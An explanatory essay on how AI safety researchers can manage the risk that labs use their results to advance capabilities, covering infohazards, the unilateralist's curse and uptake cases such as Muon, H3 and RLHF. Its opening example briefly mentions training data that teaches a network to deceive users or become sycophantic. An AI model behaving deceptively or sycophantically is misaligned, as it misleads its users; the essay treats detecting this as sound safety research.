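# How independent AI safety researchers can limit what AI labs take from their work

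## What researchers are trying to control, and why

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some of it also shows how to build stronger systems, and the companies that build the strongest ones can use whatever safety researchers publish. Researchers outside those companies may therefore want some say over who uses their results and how soon.

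Suppose a researcher finds a way to measure, partway through training, how each example is changing a neural network. People could use the measurement to find examples that train the network to deceive its users, which would help them catch bad behaviour early. A company could also use it to find examples the network no longer learns from, leave them out, and train the same network for less money. A paper that explains the first use gives the company most of what it needs for the second.

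The case is hypothetical, but parts of it already exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. It lists forecasting a model's behaviour and intervening in its training as two safety uses for the study of learning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces bad behaviour back to the data behind it. The researchers further trained small language models on datasets that were half harmless and half bad, with bad examples such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They then ranked the examples by how strongly each pushed the model towards a trait such as sycophancy. Removing the top-ranked examples and training again substantially weakened the trait. Their fastest method multiplies the network's internal activity on an example by a direction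 that represents the trait. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for the standard method. Kowal and colleagues use the method to find harmful data, but the calculation would be the same for a useful trait.

Timaeus is a research group that studies how structure forms in networks during training. In its launch post, *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), the founders wrote that basic progress in their field could speed up AI in the medium term, and that they were asking other researchers for advice. When a reader asked whether they would stop publishing by default, they replied that they had never had such a default. They decided project by project, and judged that their current projects posed no significant risk.

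A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and capabilities research is research that increases them. Uptake is a lab's use of an outside result in building its models, not just reading or citing the paper. Some cases of uptake are documented. The theory–practice gap is the work, between publication and uptake, of showing that an idea improves a real system. For example, a saving measured on a tiny network may disappear on a very large one.

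The cheaper training in the invented case is a capabilities externality, meaning unintended help that safety research gives to making AI more capable. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which uses it for gains in general ability that are a side effect of improving some measure of safety. The paper does not treat such gains as bad in themselves, since a more intelligent model may avoid more mistakes as well as do more damage.

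### Two meanings of "infohazard"

People who worry about such results often call them infohazards, short for "information hazards". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to cover both the ending of a novel, which spoils the book only for the person who hears it, and the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which may not harm its reader but could help them kill many other people.

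Conjecture, an AI safety company that published its internal secrecy policy in 2022, noted that people use "infohazard" in both of these senses. The newer word "exfohazard" avoids this ambiguity. It means information that harms the world if it spreads, whether or not it harms the person who learns it. If the training shortcut is a hazard, it would be an exfohazard.

Using "infohazard" for both a spoiler and a cheaper way to train a network makes it sound as if secrecy protects the listener in both cases. Warning someone of a spoiler does them a favour, but someone who withholds the training method denies it to people who would profit from it, for the sake of everyone else, and owes those people a reason. An organisation can exploit the same confusion to hide an embarrassing fact.

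An exfohazard can leak before it is a finished product. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as a blueprint, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a well-prepared developer, such as a frontier lab, to work out the rest. He also describes attention hazards, where the information is already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. Conjecture's policy has a similar list of presumptive hazards: code that trains networks faster, techniques for doing so, theories that lead to such techniques, and letting outsiders know that the company is even interested in a published technique for that purpose.

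### Why safety and capabilities work overlap

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thinks the overlap extends to most of the research worth doing, which would make it a bigger problem than if it were limited to one clever measurement. His argument, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

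The argument starts from the fact that engineers train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data but do not design the processes inside them. Soares expects that anyone who could see those processes in detail would find a mess of coincidences and hacks, like those often found in an old codebase or a bureaucracy. Researchers would have to understand and untangle this mess to aim the system reliably. But the mess also makes the system inefficient and prone to error, and sometimes causes it to defeat its own purposes. Untangling it would therefore also make the system more capable, because the system would reach accurate conclusions faster and miss fewer opportunities.

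Soares also guesses that the first large gains in capabilities will come before the first large gains in alignment, because faults in a network's design are probably easier to spot than faults in what it is aiming at. Alignment would then always be catching up, because whenever researchers learn something about aiming a system, someone nearby can take the part that makes it stronger. He allows one exception, an AI that has already corrected its own flaws and left little for humans to improve, but he expects that by then it would be too late.

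How much of the field Soares's argument covers depends on what counts as safety research. He is talking about deep understanding, and he dismisses training a chatbot not to say bad words as superficial. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted safety papers by topic and found that interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56% of papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. (The paper warns that the shares are unstable for years with fewer than fifty papers.) By that count, his argument applies most directly to about a third of recent safety papers, and the researcher in the opening case works in that third.

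Outside that third, the overlap varies. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that training a language model on its users' preferences, which some researchers count as safety work, tends to make the model more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models. Making a model more truthful can do the same if it means making the model more accurate, but making it honest about the information it already has need not. They place anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike any a model has processed before, at the other end. Better image classifiers tend to be better at it, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that researchers can improve it without making the classifier noticeably more accurate. Many researchers believe that most safety work has little effect on capabilities, both because it targets problems that greater capability alone would not solve and because the labs already have far more people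 and computing power working on capabilities directly.

Some researchers act on the concern without settling that question. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* came with a questionnaire that asks authors how their paper improves safety more than general capabilities. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), a paper on catching errors in models that outperform their human judges, includes answers to this questionnaire. Its authors wrote that they had deliberately removed every idea about capabilities. They conceded that later attempts to build models that pass their checks might still improve capabilities, and said the same is true of all evaluation research.

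### Speeding up some work and slowing down other work

Removing the capabilities ideas from a paper before publishing it is a small example of a general strategy. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) describe this strategy as changing the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase a risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. They model it on climate policy, where governments push low-emission technologies ahead of the alternatives. Sandbrink and colleagues credit the idea to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and writers on AI often call it "differential progress".

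The value of a safety result depends on how much more it advances safety than capabilities. A result that also makes AI more capable can still be worth publishing if it adds more protection than danger. A result that does nothing for capabilities may be worth little, because it may also do little for safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that when a measure of safety rises closely with general capabilities, ordinary progress will probably improve it anyway, so safety researchers should work on properties that do not improve with scale.

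Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. To help with foresight, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring how much a method improves the safety goal and whether it also improves performance on ordinary tasks. This test works for a method that someone can run, but it helps much less with a theory whose applications nobody has built yet, and theories are a good part of what independent researchers produce.

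### The unilateralist's curse

Changing the timing is also hard because several people may have the same idea. If four groups independently discover the training shortcut and three think it too risky to publish, the fourth may disagree and publish it, so the other three achieve only a short delay. When many people hold the same idea, the least cautious of them decides whether it spreads. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave this problem its name.

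Their model needs no villain. An action, here publication, has a true value that is the same whoever takes it. Each of N people estimates that value with some random error, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. If publication is in fact harmful, each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good, and the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 0.16, so a lone researcher with the idea would wrongly publish about one time in six. The chance that somebody publishes rises to about 50% with four researchers and 82% with ten. This happens even though they all mean well and their estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether the idea is published, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth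 in a larger group.

These figures assume that people's errors are independent. Researchers who read the same forums and talk to the same colleagues probably make many of the same mistakes, in which case ten of them are equivalent to roughly three or four independent researchers.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses up, and saw that a chain reaction could make a bomb. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later came to think that he had overestimated the German threat.

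One researcher's silence may only delay a lab from getting a result, because others may find it independently. The useful measure is how much later the lab gets the result because the researcher withheld it. If a researcher withholds a result for two years but another group publishes it after three months, the delay is at most three months.

The first remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the people concerned to share what they know and discuss it. With an exfohazard this can defeat the purpose, because telling others may be the act in dispute. People who cannot talk can instead require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if it is above 1. People can also defer to a majority vote, an existing institution,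 or their best guess at how a vote would go.

One objection is that many valued advances began with somebody who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and a vote among officials with access to them would presumably have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so deferential that they benefited from extra boldness. They suspect that modern science needs it less because it rewards being first. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* rejects this pessimism about acting alone, and says people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse doesn't affect every group, and that people who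 allow for their own fallibility suffer less from it. A researcher with an unpublished result can allow for this by considering that others may have found the same result and decided not to publish it.

### Four ways of arranging the work

How much control a researcher has over a result depends partly on who pays for the work and what they expect in return. A researcher can work for a security-minded organisation, which sets rules about what staff may share. Some of these organisations make results nondisclosed-by-default, meaning that they stay internal unless someone decides to release them. A fellowship or independent grant supports the researcher for a fixed period without an ordinary employer, while a doctorate involves several years of supervised university research and ends in a thesis. A researcher can also publish in a field that the labs do not follow, so that a lab would need time,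 skill and money to translate the result into terms it can use. Under any of these arrangements, the researcher still has to choose a release level for each result, ranging from sharing it with nobody, through named people and closed groups, to full publication.

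## How outside research reaches a frontier lab

A lab takes up outside research in five steps. Someone at the lab notices a result, believes it, implements it on the lab's systems, tests it on larger models, and adopts it in a model the lab plans to use or sell. Most results never get past the first step. Anyone trying to influence uptake needs to know which step is holding a result back. Releasing working code, for example, removes only one obstacle.

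### The five steps, as Muon took them

The adoption of Muon, a method for training neural networks faster, is unusually well documented in public. Muon is capabilities research with no safety purpose, and its inventors wanted people to use it, so it gives an idea of how quickly labs can adopt outside research when nobody tries to slow them down.

Muon is an optimizer, the rule that decides how to change a network's weights (the numbers it learns) after each batch of training examples. For nearly a decade the standard choice was an optimizer called AdamW, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Muon as its first serious challenger. Muon works on weights arranged in a matrix. It keeps a running total of recent changes to the matrix, M, which can be written as

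M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V hold a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of the change in each one. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength. Its inventors had found that a few directions dominate ordinary updates, and they suspected that the weaker ones also matter for learning.

Muon attracted attention easily because it first appeared in a contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. On 15 October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon made training 35% faster and set a new record. People who followed the contest knew about Muon before its inventors described it in a blog post, *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

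It is harder to get a result believed. Researchers have announced many optimizers that they say beat AdamW, often by wide margins, but almost nobody uses them. Keller Jordan, lead author of the Muon optimizer, thinks this is usually because the researchers compared their method with a badly tuned AdamW. In a contest, a new method has to beat the previous record, which other people have already worked hard to improve. Muon also takes slightly longer per step than AdamW, so anyone who could make AdamW learn as much per step could have taken the record back by switching back to it. Seven researchers set the next twelve records, and all of them kept Muon.

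People still disagree about how much Muon helps. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues carefully tuned each competing optimizer in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) and found that the advantage of Muon and its relatives over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times on their smallest models to 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion weights. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had measured an advantage of about two times in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). A lab that spends millions on a training run may well adopt a method for an advantage of only 1.1 times.

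Jordan and colleagues' *Muon optimizer* (2024) is a package that a hobbyist can install with one command. According to its instructions, someone with a well-tuned AdamW setup should only need to adjust one setting to switch. Switching took much more work for a company, because large training runs split the optimizer's data among many processors. AdamW treats each number separately, so each processor can update its own share alone, but Muon needs the whole matrix at once. Liu and colleagues wrote a version that gathers the pieces, calculates the full update, and has each processor discard the parts it does not need.

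Testing at scale then exposed faults that small models had hidden. Muon's advantage faded as Moonshot trained larger models on more text, because the weights kept growing until the computer's number format could no longer represent them accurately. Shrinking all the weights slightly at every step, a standard part of AdamW, fixed this. The other fault came from the shape of the matrices. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical size of Muon's change to each weight is

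√(1 / max(A, B))

which is about 0.03 when the longer side is 1,024 and about 0.008 when it is 16,384. The largest matrices therefore learned too slowly, while small ones could become unstable. Moonshot's corrected rule is

new W = W − η(0.2 · √max(A, B) · O + λW)

where W is the weight matrix, O is Muon's evened-out update, η is the learning rate and λ controls the shrinking. The square root cancels the effect of shape, and the factor of 0.2 makes the changes about as large as AdamW's, so that engineers can reuse the settings they already have.

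Moonshot used this rule to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper appeared on 24 February 2025, four months after the contest record, with 28 authors. They had worked on three questions that Jordan's blog post left open: whether Muon would work on large models, whether it could run across many processors, and whether it would help after the first stage of training. A lab can use the limitations listed at the end of a paper to decide what to work on next.

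Adoption followed in July 2025 with Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The larger scale caused another fault, in which some of the internal scores that the model uses to decide which words to attend to grew out of control. Kimi's announcement notes that this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW, and the engineers had to invent a further correction.

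Later adopters had less work to do. *MeqMuon* (2026) records that DeepSeek-V4 used Moonshot's changes, with 0.18 in place of 0.2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the other models trained with Muon. By then users could switch Muon on in DeepSpeed, a common training library, as a PyTorch guide explains. So the first company to convert a result does most of the work, and if it publishes what it learned, it reduces the work for everyone else.

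Automation is reducing the work involved in some of these steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents ran about 10,000 optimizer experiments in two weeks and beat the best human entry. AI systems that search papers and reimplement them also make outside research easier to notice and convert.

### Hiring the author

A lab can also hire the person who produced the result. Jordan later joined OpenAI, and Yuchen Jin, who had supplied most of the computing time for Muon, wrote in June 2025 that Jordan got the job because of the blog post. Jin also guessed that Jordan might now be training GPT-5 with Muon. The hire gave OpenAI somebody who knew which variations had failed, which settings were delicate and what he would have tried next, little of which fits in a paper. An author on the staff can also argue for the idea in meetings with the lab's engineers.

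New staff also bring in other people's results. Jianlin Su created RoPE, a way of representing word order that many language models now use. He later worked at Moonshot, was the second author of its Muon paper, and published an explanation of why the company chose Muon. Someone with that background can tell a promising outside idea from a weak one sooner than most engineers.

A safety researcher's unpublished result can still reach a lab if the researcher later takes a job there. Only a promise to someone else or the researcher's own restraint would then prevent them from using it.

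### The "nobody cares" model

Muon's inventors entered a contest, released code and published their logs. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, argued in 2022 that a researcher who does none of this will usually be ignored. He calls this the "nobody cares" model. The median paper gets roughly no citations beyond its authors' own, and most people who do cite a paper have not read all of it. Each reader passes the idea on to fewer than one other person on average, so interest dies out. Work therefore stays private by default, and getting it noticed takes a lot of effort. Wentworth thinks this lack of attention is the main reason most alignment theory has not advanced capabilities, and that most theorists should keep relying on it.

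His explanation is the gap between theory and practice. Most theoretical ideas, including most that sound good to intelligent people, do little when tried on a real system. Those that do work usually need months of effort, often further insights, and sometimes components that do not exist yet. Clever ideas fail especially often in machine learning, so practitioners are right to wait for evidence that an idea works before spending time on it. The gap slows down anyone who tries to apply a theory and stops most people from trying.

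A striking demonstration removes both protections, because it shows practitioners that somebody has already crossed the gap. Reputation can have a similar effect, because people will read a speculative paper by someone who is well known or whose earlier ideas worked. Wentworth therefore limits his advice to theorists who publish no impressive demonstrations, who have little name recognition outside alignment, and whose work would not directly advance capabilities by much. He recommends stricter privacy for more dangerous results.

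The model also limits what an author can do later. Suppose a theorist publishes ten papers that nobody reads, and then builds a system that impresses everyone. Readers will go back to the ten papers, which the theorist can no longer withdraw. An author who relies on obscurity therefore has to avoid attracting interest, at least until the earlier work is clearly harmless, or keep the interesting later work secret. That is hard for someone who needs grants, collaborators or a job. The constraint mainly affects authors whose early work turns out to matter for capabilities. Wentworth expects that most early theory will not, which would leave its author free to become famous.

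One reader objected that obscurity might fail all at once. A theorist who publishes each harmless-looking piece could find that 95% of a dangerous advance is already public and a stranger can supply the rest. Wentworth guessed that, as long as nobody had seen a demonstration, publishing 95% of the insights would cut the time before an outsider built the advance by perhaps 10%, and publishing all of them by perhaps 20%. He compared the published insights to an unfinished software library, since somebody who needs the function will usually write it from scratch without ever finding the library. He had no data behind these percentages, and the Muon case suggests they would be far too low once a demonstration exists. He did accept the reader's point that work good enough to help with alignment is also the work most likely to help with capabilities.

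### Byrnes and Kosoy on obscurity

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's methods might carry over to AI, thought Wentworth was worrying about the wrong readers. Byrnes worries about a few pioneers working on the next big idea long before it arrives, and cares little about the thousands of practitioners who follow whatever is popular. He compared such a pioneer to someone trying to build the first rocket in a world where the fastest vehicle is a train. The rocket builder ignores newspaper reports about every improvement in track and searches the obscure literature on heat-resistant tiles, because the rocket will not fly without them. Ideally, Byrnes thought, a researcher would work out the whole path to human-level AI, which he admitted is hard, tell nobody, and then avoid publishing anything on that path, however useless it looked.

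Wentworth largely conceded the point. He had expected such pioneers to matter most anyway, and he could not see why they would miss his own work. So few people do technical research on abstraction, his subject, that anyone looking for it could plausibly come across him. He also thought a pioneer could recognise the right theory after a few days' attention, without a demonstration. But he suggested that people who researched the subject that deeply would probably also come across the arguments for taking alignment seriously. Byrnes replied that he takes useful ideas from writers while ignoring what they say about alignment, and that others could do the same to him.

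The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, made nearly the opposite complaint, that obscurity defeats the purpose of the research. She does not expect to build a safe AI alone, so her work can only help if the people who do build one know about it. Other researchers must also extend it, and many of the best candidates work in ordinary computer science and have never heard of the field. Talented people also want recognition and will avoid a subject that cannot offer it. Kosoy accepts that her theories could speed up capabilities, but she thinks AI built on theoretical understanding is more likely to go well than AI built by trial and error, even if it arrives sooner.

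Wentworth answered that a theory can reach the right readers without becoming popular. People who work through the alignment problem step by step will run into the questions his theory addresses, while engineers who only want more capable systems are less likely to ask them. He agreed that some later stages will need a large community, but thought it would mostly need practical tools, and that the underlying theory could stay little known. Kosoy was not satisfied, because she could imagine a group that would have used alignment research if it were famous, but builds a dangerous system because the research is obscure.

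Wentworth's answer to Kosoy is hard to reconcile with his concession to Byrnes. If a well-informed alignment researcher can find an obscure theory by knowing what to look for, so can a well-informed pioneer in capabilities. Obscurity can hide the theory from only one of them if they are asking different questions. That may be true of a theory about how an AI's goals could drift over time. It is much less likely for the previous section's hypothetical measurement, which identifies the training examples a network has stopped learning from, because engineers who want cheaper training are already looking for such a measurement.

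### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

An induction head is a component of a language model that looks back for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that whatever came next then will come next again. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" once and "Harry" turns up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter". In March 2022, a team at Anthropic led by Catherine Olsson published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which argued that these components may account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it. The team was trying to understand models, with safety in mind.

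Nine months later, researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo used those ideas to design a new kind of network. Most language models rely on attention, which compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text so far, but they had been worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out why, using two small tests of the kind Anthropic had linked to learning from context. In one, the model had to recall the symbol that had followed a marker earlier in a sequence. In the other, it had to look up a value by its key.

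On the first test, an attention model scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the state space models had no way to remember what came after a particular event or to compare words across a text. They designed a layer called H3 to do both, and it scored 100% and 99.8% on the two tests. On ordinary web text, H3 came close to a standard model of the same size, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the standard one. The largest hybrid had 2.7 billion weights and beat comparable models on most of the language tasks tested.

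In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the tests harder and used them to design a successor, Hyena. They too said their tests came from interpretability research. With 335 million weights, Hyena matched a standard model using 20% less computation, and on very long texts its main operation ran 100 times faster than an optimised version of attention.

Some safety researchers took H3 as the first concrete case of interpretability advancing capabilities. Others replied in 2023 that no such improvement had lasted once models grew larger. Neither H3 nor Hyena has appeared in the published designs of the leading chatbots. The Arc Institute and its collaborators used Hyena at large scale in another field, as the basis of the Evo models, which they trained on DNA. H3 had more influence on language models, through an architecture called Mamba. Tri Dao, a co-author of H3, and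 Albert Gu built part of H3's design into Mamba in December 2023 and tested it on an induction-head task. In March 2024 AI21 Labs released Jamba, a model with 52 billion weights that mixes Mamba layers with attention, and Nvidia has since used similar mixtures.

It is hard to judge how much of this depended on Anthropic. The Stanford group took a way of finding a weakness, which they then had to repair themselves. The key-and-value test was older than the Anthropic paper, so they might have found the weakness without that paper. Christopher Potts, of Stanford, nonetheless lists H3 among the field's successes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He wants interpretability researchers to produce more improvements of this kind, partly to win over sceptical colleagues. A safety researcher who hopes nobody will apply a result may therefore have collaborators who want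 it applied.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example in arguments about whether safety research helps the labs. The central paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, with Paul Christiano as first author. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of an AI system attempting a task and asked which was better. They trained a second network to predict these choices, then trained the first system to earn high scores from this network. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which a scoring rule is hard to write by hand.

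"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was safety research. It used people's choices between examples of behaviour to train AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but not specify. OpenAI staff later applied the method to language models, including InstructGPT. The company made InstructGPT the default for its paying customers in January 2022, after some of them had tested versions for about a year. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used much the same method.

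This was uptake within a lab more than uptake from outside. OpenAI's product teams did not have to discover the paper or wonder whether to trust it, since its authors were colleagues. Uptake still took four and a half years, largely because language models good enough for the work to be useful did not exist in 2017. By Wentworth's point about missing components, a long delay is little evidence of how well a result was protected, because the delay can end when somebody else supplies the missing part.

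Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that people needed to get a basic method working before they could make much progress on harder alignment problems, such as supervising an AI whose work they cannot check. He thought RLHF mattered less commercially than critics assumed, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thought labs would have developed RLHF without this research as it became more valuable. If labs had gone without RLHF, he thought people would have underestimated their models for longer, and the eventual jump in usefulness would have been more sudden.

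Critics, including Oliver Habryka, objected that RLHF had helped make ChatGPT popular and that this popularity had drawn money and competitors into AI. The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. People preferred models trained only to imitate good answers to GPT-3, as Christiano's argument requires, but they liked models trained with feedback even more. His claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway is plausible, since DeepMind had helped write the first paper. If so, silence from OpenAI's safety team would have caused a delay of perhaps a year or two, though nobody can check that.

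### Attention sinks

When a language model reads a word, its attention weights show how much it draws on each earlier word. A formula called softmax calculates them. If the raw score for word i is xᵢ, its weight is

exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

so the weights always add up to 1, even when no earlier word is relevant. In September 2023 Guangxuan Xiao of MIT and colleagues, some of them at Meta, reported in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models deal with this by putting the spare weight on the first few words, whatever those words are. They called these words attention sinks. If a program deleted the start of a long conversation to save memory, the model's output fell apart, and keeping just the first four tokens repaired it.

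Two months earlier the blogger Evan Miller had proposed a simple change to the formula, adding 1 to the bottom of the fraction so that a model could attend to nothing. OpenAI used a version of this in gpt-oss, a pair of models it released in August 2025. Each attention head learns its own number b, and the formula becomes

exp(xᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

OpenAI compares the change to both earlier ideas in its description of the models. Potts counts studies of attention sinks as interpretability work and credits them with many fundamental improvements, although Xiao and colleagues were mainly trying to make models run efficiently on long texts. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a leading American lab using a design close to one outsiders had published. It became public only because OpenAI released the models' weights, which would have let outsiders examine the design even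 without OpenAI's description.

### How long uptake took, and what the cases leave out

From publication to the first large model, these results took between 4 and 55 months.

| Result | Venue and date | First large-scale use | Months elapsed | Who did the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Research paper, June 2017 | InstructGPT as OpenAI's default, January 2022 | 55 | OpenAI staff |
| Induction heads | Anthropic's research website, March 2022 | Jamba, March 2024, by way of H3 and Mamba | 24 | University researchers, then AI21 Labs |
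| Attention sinks | Research paper, September 2023 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | 23 | OpenAI staff |
| Muon | Speed contest, October 2024, then a blog post | Moonlight, February 2025 | 4 | Moonshot AI staff |

Where a result was published seems to have mattered less than the evidence that came with it. Muon had no formal paper until a company wrote one, but it had a contest record and working code. All four results came with a demonstration, a well-known lab's name or both, as Wentworth's model predicts.

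The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because every result in the table succeeded. A theory that an engineer reads, tries for a week and drops leaves little record, and a paper that nobody opens leaves even less. Jordan's long list of forgotten optimizers gives some idea of how many fail for each one that succeeds, as Muon did. The months in the table therefore show how long uptake takes when it happens, not how likely it is.

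Labs also hide some of their successes. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek publish detailed accounts of how they train their models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal much less about their best ones. One of the last three could have used an obscure theoretical paper years ago without its author ever finding out. Byrnes worries about this case, which would leave no more public evidence than a failure.

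The table also leaves out slow uptake of recent work, because a result published in late 2024 can only appear in it if a lab took it up within about two years. The falling numbers therefore don't prove that labs are taking up research faster. Measuring that would require choosing a set of papers on the day they came out, before anyone knew which would matter, and following all of them for years with the labs' cooperation.

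## Deciding whether a result needs holding back

Most safety results do not need holding back, and a researcher can usually establish this in an afternoon by asking the cheap questions first:

1. State the result in one sentence.
2. Ask whether it directly makes training cheaper or models stronger.
3. Ask what safety work it enables.
4. Estimate how soon others will find it.
5. Ask one or two informed people.
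6. Decide.

The sentence should state what somebody can do with the result that they could not do before. A safety researcher might describe the measurement from the opening example as "we can track how each training example changes a network", which sounds harmless. An engineer would say "we can tell which examples are no longer worth paying to train on". Both versions are worth writing, because someone who writes only the safety version may never notice the engineer's.

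If neither version describes cheaper training or a stronger model, the researcher can normally publish and skip the remaining questions.

### Direct and indirect help

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asks whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, says authors should reconsider publishing results such as a better way to set a network's starting weights, a trick that gets more work out of each processor, or any other cheap improvement to training, if they have checked the improvement in small or medium-sized experiments. Conjecture's list of presumed hazards is similar but also includes untested theories.

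Indirect help is much harder to rule out. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 RLHF paper, pointed out that companies hesitate to deploy models that are unreliable or that state falsehoods with confidence. Making models more robust or honest therefore makes them easier to sell, and sales pay for further development. Dan Hendrycks, whose questionnaire asks authors about capabilities externalities, replied that commercial value is different from general capability. He thought anyone who worried about every indirect contribution to AI progress would have to stop discussing AI risk, since the discussion draws attention and money to AI.

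Hendrycks's narrower meaning is more useful for the question about training and performance, because researchers can check for it with his test on ordinary tasks. Almost any successful safety method makes AI easier to sell, so asking about sales would not separate the risky results from the rest.

### Christiano's estimate

In 2023 Conjecture argued in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that researchers should demand overwhelming evidence before advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. Christiano answered that the argument needed numbers, and offered a simple way to estimate how much harm safety research does through its side effects:

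harm as a share of benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety (preventing AI from destroying humanity). Christiano put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the field, and called the estimate very conservative.

B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects when choosing projects, as a fraction of how much they would by working on capabilities directly. He guessed that B is 10%.

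C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He guessed that C is 10.

Each month, the safety field makes one month of safety progress and also advances capabilities by A × B months. Each month of capabilities progress does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the ratio of harm to benefit is A × B × C. If B is 0.1 and C is 10, the harm is 1% of the benefit when A is 1%, and 10% when A is 10%. With A at 10%, a month of safety research brings powerful AI about seven hours closer, which is as bad as losing three days of safety progress.

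The three terms are multiplied together, so a tenfold change in any of them matters equally. B drives the answer because people disagree about it most. Christiano thought that many people in the safety community would put it near 100%, and that for good alignment work some would say ten times as much as direct capabilities research, or 1,000%. With C kept at 10, the results are:

| | B = 10% | B = 100% | B = 1,000% |
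|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| A = 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano said he would start to think about side effects if he believed B was 100%, and that they would become a major consideration in choosing projects at 1,000%. His own figure is low because safety researchers are not trying to speed anything up. He also guessed that adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because they would get in each other's way and because computing power matters so much.

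He made one further correction, which brought his personal estimate down to about 1%. Capabilities research, he thought, accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer. The rest includes better chips, experience with products and the training of new staff. He also warned that avoiding topics is expensive. Ruling out 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%, because the remaining topics would become crowded. (Four times 30% is more than the whole field, so this can only be a rough guess.)

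Newer figures for A do not change much. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in other safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If only the technical researchers are counted, A would be 1% with 60,000 AI researchers worldwide and 10% with 6,000.

C is harder to estimate. Christiano based it on how many useful things besides safety research are happening in the world, since faster AI leaves less time for all of them. He expected C to rise as governments and the public began to respond to AI, so his 2023 figure of 10 may now be too low.

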